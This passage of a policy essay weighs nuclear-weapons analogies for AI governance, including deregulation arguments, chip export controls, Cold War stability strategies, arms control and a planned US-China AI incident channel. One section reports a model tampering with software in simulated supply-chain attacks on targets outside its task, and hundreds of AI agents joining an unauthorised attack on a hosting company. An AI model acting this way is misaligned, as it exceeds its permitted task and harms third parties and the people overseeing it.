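Gilad Abiri, a law professor, makes a related argument about regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, whose title adapts mutual assured destruction. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute that AI raises serious security problems. He accepts the goal of national security and tests whether deregulation serves it. He argues that the belief depends on three promises, and he rejects each.

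- **A lasting lead.** Software spreads quickly. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage.
- **Faster innovation.** He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation.
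- **More security.** Without rules, he expects easier disinformation and cyberattacks at first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

The argument about the lead is the best supported, but it may not hold if AI systems begin to improve themselves, as supporters of MAIM expect. A lead of a few months could then matter greatly, even if it never had before. Abiri would reply that a country should not want to reach that point first with a system it cannot control. The evidence on innovation is weaker, because the effects of a rule that encouraged carmakers to build electric cars may be a poor guide to the effects of a rule that delays the release of a model.

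The boldest attempt to apply this thinking was a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, so an audience had again refused an exceptional measure.

In this case, the alleged emergency served to keep state governments from using powers they already had, whereas in the usual picture of securitisation a government claims an emergency and takes more power. Companies gained a security argument against rules that many of them would have opposed anyway, so it is hard to say how much the talk of an arms race added. Wæver warned in 1993 that states may exploit claims about security to expand their power without justification, and the proposed ban suggests that companies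 can exploit such claims too.

### When the alarm is justified

Some AI dangers may deserve exceptional treatment. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs by tampering with software that others would install. The figure for an earlier model was 6.3 percent.

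Companies can gain from making their products sound powerful, so their warnings need checking. But a government institute ran these tests, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported after an investigation that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is much better evidence of a threat than American officials had of the missile gap.

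A real threat justifies only the measures that reduce it. A crash programme to build more capable AI would do little to stop hacking agents and could produce more dangerous ones. Better protection for model weights, safer test environments and limits on access would address the danger directly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that such measures can help other countries even when a government adopts them for selfish reasons. If Washington made companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, the weights would also be harder for criminals to steal.

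They compare this with biological weapons, which the United States gave up partly so that its own research would not help adversaries obtain them. Governments first acted on their own security interests and later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Treating something as a national security issue can therefore be a step towards cooperation if rivals share the danger.

Nuclear comparisons can also support restraint directly. The 2023 statement on extinction cited nuclear war in calling for the risk from AI to be treated as a global priority, rather than for an American victory. In a 2024 statement from Beijing, scientists from several countries described AI as a possible existential risk and called for technical research and a prudent international regime to control it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place this statement in the risk category because the scientists wanted governments to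 manage the danger through regular institutions.

However, appeals on behalf of humanity have a poor record. Nathan Sears, whose 2023 doctoral thesis Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, concluded that past attempts failed mainly because great powers put their own power and security ahead of humanity's survival. Buzan and Wæver suggested that such appeals struggle because humanity as a whole, unlike a nation, has no clear rival to define itself against.

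### Alarm without control

American policy in late 2026 fits this pattern. Developers were among those warning about AI, and on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A few days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

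On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By then the administration had spoken of superintelligence, a race for dominance and a new Manhattan Project, yet it had imposed fewer duties on AI companies than governments impose on drug makers.

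In the theory's terms, the companies' claim that AI itself was dangerous did not persuade the President to accept binding rules. The claim that China might win influenced him more, and it was a reason not to slow companies down.

The Biden administration had done almost the reverse. Its 2023 order used calm language about managing risk but relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their training runs and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such requirements are normal in aviation and medicine. Biden used an emergency law for a modest rule that Congress could have passed as ordinary legislation. Because the rule depended on a presidential order, Trump could cancel it on his first day in office.

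## Where does the nuclear comparison help, and how can it be used well?

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison while accepting its critics' usual point that AI differs greatly from the bomb. In the 43 works she reviewed, scholars used the comparison for three purposes that do not depend on close similarity: borrowing nuclear-era concepts, learning which policies are unlikely to work, and finding precedents for ideas that would otherwise seem too radical to discuss.

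### Concepts, warnings and bold ideas

Deterrence theorists spent decades distinguishing ideas that people often confuse, such as punishment and denial, or a threat and the assurance that must accompany it. A strategist can use these concepts to identify which condition for deterrence AI fails to meet. Researchers can also combine them with ideas from other fields, which can reveal risks that copying nuclear policy would not. Stafford and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, combined the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. In their model, spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

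A warning drawn from nuclear history requires more similarity between the two cases than Hatz allows. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety research until they are close to powerful AI, because rivals would steal the key ideas and leave them little time. This follows only if AI laboratories leak about as badly as Los Alamos did. A past failure predicts another only if the same cause is at work. Hatz's claim does hold in the opposite case, where a policy worked for nuclear weapons and probably would not work for AI. Inspectors can account for uranium by the gram, but this method would not detect the theft of a model, because copying it leaves the original in place.

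The nuclear comparison needs the least similarity between the two technologies when it serves as a precedent for a bold idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an arrangement called NPT+, which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. They can point out that governments discussed something more radical in 1946. But a precedent can make an idea respectable without making it practical. Hatz mentions that the physicist Niels Bohr put the case for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt. In September 1944 they rejected it and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. Precedents can also make dangerous ideas respectable. For example, people who know that Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 will find it easier to imagine bombing a data centre.

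The analogy serves all three purposes only if its user remembers how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Scholars have room for caveats, but officials often meet an analogy in a speech or a short briefing. Written caveats may not help either, since George Ball listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam and Johnson escalated anyway. Officials also sometimes keep a nuclear term without its original meaning. In November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Trump and Xi promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear strategists used "strategic stability" in a much narrower sense, but here it seems to mean generally good relations.

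Other officials have used the nuclear comparison more carefully. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wanted a "permissive action link for AI". Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared them with the Soviet Union. Matheny reasoned that a country should want its competitors to use such a technology as much as it wants to use it itself. Because he gave this reason, others can check whether it applies to AI. Jeffrey Ding's research, which Hatz reviews, suggests that it applies only in part, because sharing a more complex safety technology exposes more sensitive information and so requires more trust between rivals.

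### Chips as uranium

The plan to control AI by controlling chips borrows from how governments control uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Most power reactors need fuel that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes a large plant, so inspectors who track the material and the plants have a good chance of discovering who is trying to build a bomb.

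Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some useful ways. They are physical and expensive, and few organisations can make them. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the comparison, acknowledge that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips, that TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and that Nvidia similarly dominates its own part of the industry. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms do not.

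Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and a smuggler could move that in one shipment. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. If customs officers catch 5 percent of illegal shipments, a single shipment of uranium gets through 95 percent of the time, but 100 shipments of chips have only a 0.6 percent chance of all getting through. The smuggler would still receive most of the chips, but the authorities would know about the effort.

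| Feature | Bomb-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few plants, mostly under state control | Few companies, in a few friendly countries | Strong leverage while it lasts |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Give off heat, like any computer | Inspectors need sales records and power data |
| Civilian use | Very little | Most of the market | Controls hurt ordinary business |
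| Amount needed | Roughly fixed | Falls as algorithms improve | Limits go out of date |
| Product | A bomb, which nobody can copy | A model, which anyone with the file can copy | Controls on chips come too late once the weights leak |

The nuclear comparison fits civilian use least well. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. The United States has therefore agreed to help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy on condition that they avoid the steps that lead to a bomb. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist design a poison. Developers can train a model to refuse, but others can cheaply undo this with further training.

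Better algorithms also weaken the comparison. Suppose that each year they halve the compute needed for a given ability. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,100 in five years, which a modest company could buy. Chip controls might therefore keep a rival behind the leader, but they could not stop it for long from gaining a particular ability, such as writing dangerous malware. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls delay rivals, and that what matters is how a government uses the extra time. They add that if free models a little behind the best are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile chips.

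Horowitz and Kahn's other main argument supports chip controls more than they suggest. They observe that even one old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They see this as a reason to drop the non-proliferation model, and they are right if the aim is to keep everyone else out. But the same difference makes leaky controls more useful for chips than for uranium. Uranium controls have failed once smugglers get enough for one bomb past the inspectors, but a rival that wanted 100,000 chips is still short if smugglers get 10,000 past customs.

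The history of uranium shows why relying on a shortage is risky. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy up the world's uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. The Soviets found ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and tested a bomb in 1949.

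American chip policy in late 2026 aims more to preserve a lead than to cut China off from chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence. He added that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own, and was probably many years behind. Trump suggested that the United States might sell China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer ones had overtaken them. Nuclear suppliers do not sell rivals their second-best bomb material, but selling second-best chips makes sense because the value of the technology depends on being ahead.

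Computing power, unlike enriched uranium, can be rented over the internet, so Chinese companies have been able to use American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. A new American rule addresses this problem. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that it would require licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chip rules offer China very little in return for complying, so it has a strong incentive to evade them.

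### Threatening or riding it out

Someone who looks to the Cold War for advice about stability can find several different lessons there.

| What kept the Cold War stable | Matching policy for AI | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each side could ruin the other | Threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance | Rivals can see a bid coming, and sabotage works |
| Neither side could disarm the other | Protect and disperse data centres | No sudden breakthrough lets the leader dominate |
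| Each side reassured the other | Promise not to attack, and talk regularly | Rivals can find reasons to believe the promises |
| Each side counted the other's weapons | Register chips and inspect data centres | The number of chips is a good guide to the danger |

Researchers at RAND have reached opposite conclusions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory, which strategists developed during the nuclear age, and starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first. The single round matters because countries that interact only once have no reason to build trust, whereas the Cold War superpowers faced each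 other for more than forty years.

Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, base their advice on survivability. In nuclear strategy, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, so a president did not have to launch on a warning that might be false. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

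Mazarr combines survivability with reassurance in what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and defend its data centres. He puts the most weight on making society more resilient by protecting infrastructure, training the public and preparing to work through disruption. This follows from his forecast that advanced AI will bring a series of separate dangers, few of them from great powers. Threatening to sabotage Chinese data centres would not protect against dangers such as a criminal releasing a pathogen.

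The economic benefits of resilience may also exceed its cost. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to be a normal part of life and argues that a modest advantage in coping with them could compound over time. For example, suppose two economies would each grow by 4 percent a year without accidents. If accidents reduced annual growth by half a percentage point in one and by one and a half points in the other, the first would be about 21 percent larger after 20 years.

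The main objection to these plans is that they would protect a reckless project as well as a responsible one. If AI might suddenly give one country control over the rest, well-defended data centres would let the leader race ahead without fear of attack, and its rivals would lose the means to stop it. Mazarr's answer depends on his forecast that this won't happen. A government that is unsure would want to monitor its rival, but hiding data centres to protect them from attack would also hide them from inspectors.

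Submarine arms control may offer a way round this. Under the 1972 arms agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile submarines as they were built, although neither could reliably find them at sea. The AI equivalent would be to count chips as they leave the factory without tracking where each one goes. This would work only while a few factories make nearly all the best chips and China agrees to have its own chips counted.

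### Human control and arms control

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to confirm that it is keeping to this. But each has its own reason to comply, because a machine that could start a nuclear war would also endanger the country that owned it.

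After the Shenzhen meeting two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account is more general and describes what Xi proposed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how it would be monitored.

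The new understanding covers far more than the old one and is much vaguer. A nuclear launch is easier to recognise than a "major military operation". A commander who approves a software-generated list of a thousand targets is involved in the decision, even if he has no time to judge any of them.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz, who both work at an American national laboratory, chose the nuclear comparison because nuclear arms control dealt with comparable dangers, left the longest record of verifiable agreements between rival superpowers, and is familiar to AI researchers. They argue that arms control reduced the nuclear danger by limiting weapons that made both sides nervous, and that doing the same for AI needs verification tools that do not exist yet.

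Their best example comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will escalate a crisis. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet give results that experts on both sides would accept.

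Fujimoto and Benz take the nuclear comparison too far at two points. They present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as an example of arms control, although it is a threat of sabotage and requires no agreement. They also invite readers to "insert AI in place of nuclear weapons" in a short history of the Cold War. In that history each side acquires forces that can survive a first strike, and no one has established what the equivalent for AI would be. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the great powers have reached that point with AI.

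The paper's practical advice is more cautious. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for treaties and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. They also want researchers to test whether the amount of compute predicts danger more closely in military systems than in general-purpose ones. If it does, governments could limit compute for military AI without restricting civilian AI, though inspectors would still have to check that armies were not using civilian chips.

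Arms control is weak even for nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

States can also reduce tension without a treaty. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), Eoin McNamara recommends a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one state makes a voluntary concession and keeps urging others to match it. In June 1963, for example, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did, and the superpowers signed a partial test ban that August. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most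 likely to try this with AI, because it trails the leaders and cares less about military advantage. For the same reasons, however, its concessions would give the United States and China little to match. AI companies may be better placed to try it. In September, for example, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

### Other comparisons

People who reach for a different comparison tend to notice different things about AI.

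| Comparison | What people notice | What they may miss | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | AI spreads through the whole economy and gains value gradually | Deliberate misuse, and systems that act on their own | Technical standards and investment |
| Nuclear winter | Harm spreads through connected systems | The benefits of AI, and the choices rivals make | Monitoring and resilience |
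| Cyber norms | States can renounce a practice without giving up the tool | Accidents that no government ordered | Narrow pledges |
| Biological weapons | Useful research can have dangerous results | How easily software spreads | Laboratory safety rules, and bans that are hard to verify |

AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear weapons in one important way, the difficulty of agreeing on inspections. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why governments have never agreed on them under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Private companies are involved as well as states, laboratories all over the world can do the research, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three apply to AI. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly enlarged its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed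 contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The case shows the risk of relying on a government to report its own accidents.

The law of the sea and of space offers rules about behaviour. Klyman and Piliero recommend the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which bars American and Soviet (now Russian) ships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other without limiting how many ships either side has. It also requires advance notice of some dangerous activities, and they suggest states could similarly give notice of large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Nobody treated this as an attack. Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three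 million Canadian dollars. This case is a better guide than any missile crisis to what the United States might owe Australia after an American company's AI agent opens files on a government portal.

### Testing an analogy before relying on it

Neustadt and May's advice, adapted for AI, gives a short procedure that an official could follow before relying on any comparison:

1. Write down what you know about the present case, what is unclear, and what you are presuming.
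2. List the likenesses and differences. For each difference, ask whether the policy you want to borrow depends on it.
3. Do the same with a second comparison, preferably one that suggests a different policy.
4. Name the evidence that would change your mind. Neustadt and May took this step from Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the panel that discussed swine flu in 1976, who asked what new evidence should change the plan for mass vaccination.

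The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is a good test of the comparison, because people liken it to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow opened the hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken hours to arrive.

Both governments announced the AI channel after a summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet in November. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators had already discussed AI in trade talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They do not yet use the same terms. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super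 intelligence", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported, but the Chinese text says "AI".

In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. According to the Chinese account, the two sides promised greater cooperation on AI at Shenzhen. The leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Supporters of the channel assume that each government will know about incidents in its own country, report them honestly and pick up the phone.

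The hotline is comparable mainly because AI could also lead a rival to mistake an accident for an attack. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. An American or Chinese leader could send a similar message to explain that an AI agent was out of control.

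The most important difference is that Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, while a government may not know what a private company's agent has done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on when to notify each other. The superpowers took a similar step in 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

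The channel could do harm if companies don't report accidents to their own governments. Suppose American officials trace 100 intrusions to Chinese AI agents, of which 80 were accidents and 20 were deliberate. Without a channel, they should put the chance that any one intrusion was deliberate at 20 percent. If Beijing reports 60 of the accidents, 20 of the 40 unreported intrusions are deliberate, so the chance for each of those rises to 50 percent. An unreported accident then looks more suspicious, even if Beijing didn't report it only because a company never told it. Beijing could also report a deliberate attack as an accident.

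The military phone lines between the United States and China are a useful second comparison because they involve the same two countries. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His refusal suggests that contacts between technical staff may be more durable than a line that leaders use only in emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for the two countries to develop "a habit of talking".

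The channel is therefore worth setting up, but governments should not expect it to work as the hotline did until each can find out what its own companies' agents are doing. Laws in both countries requiring companies to report incidents would justify more confidence, as would a prompt warning about a real intrusion. If Beijing stopped answering during the next dispute over chips, the comparison with the hotline would have failed.
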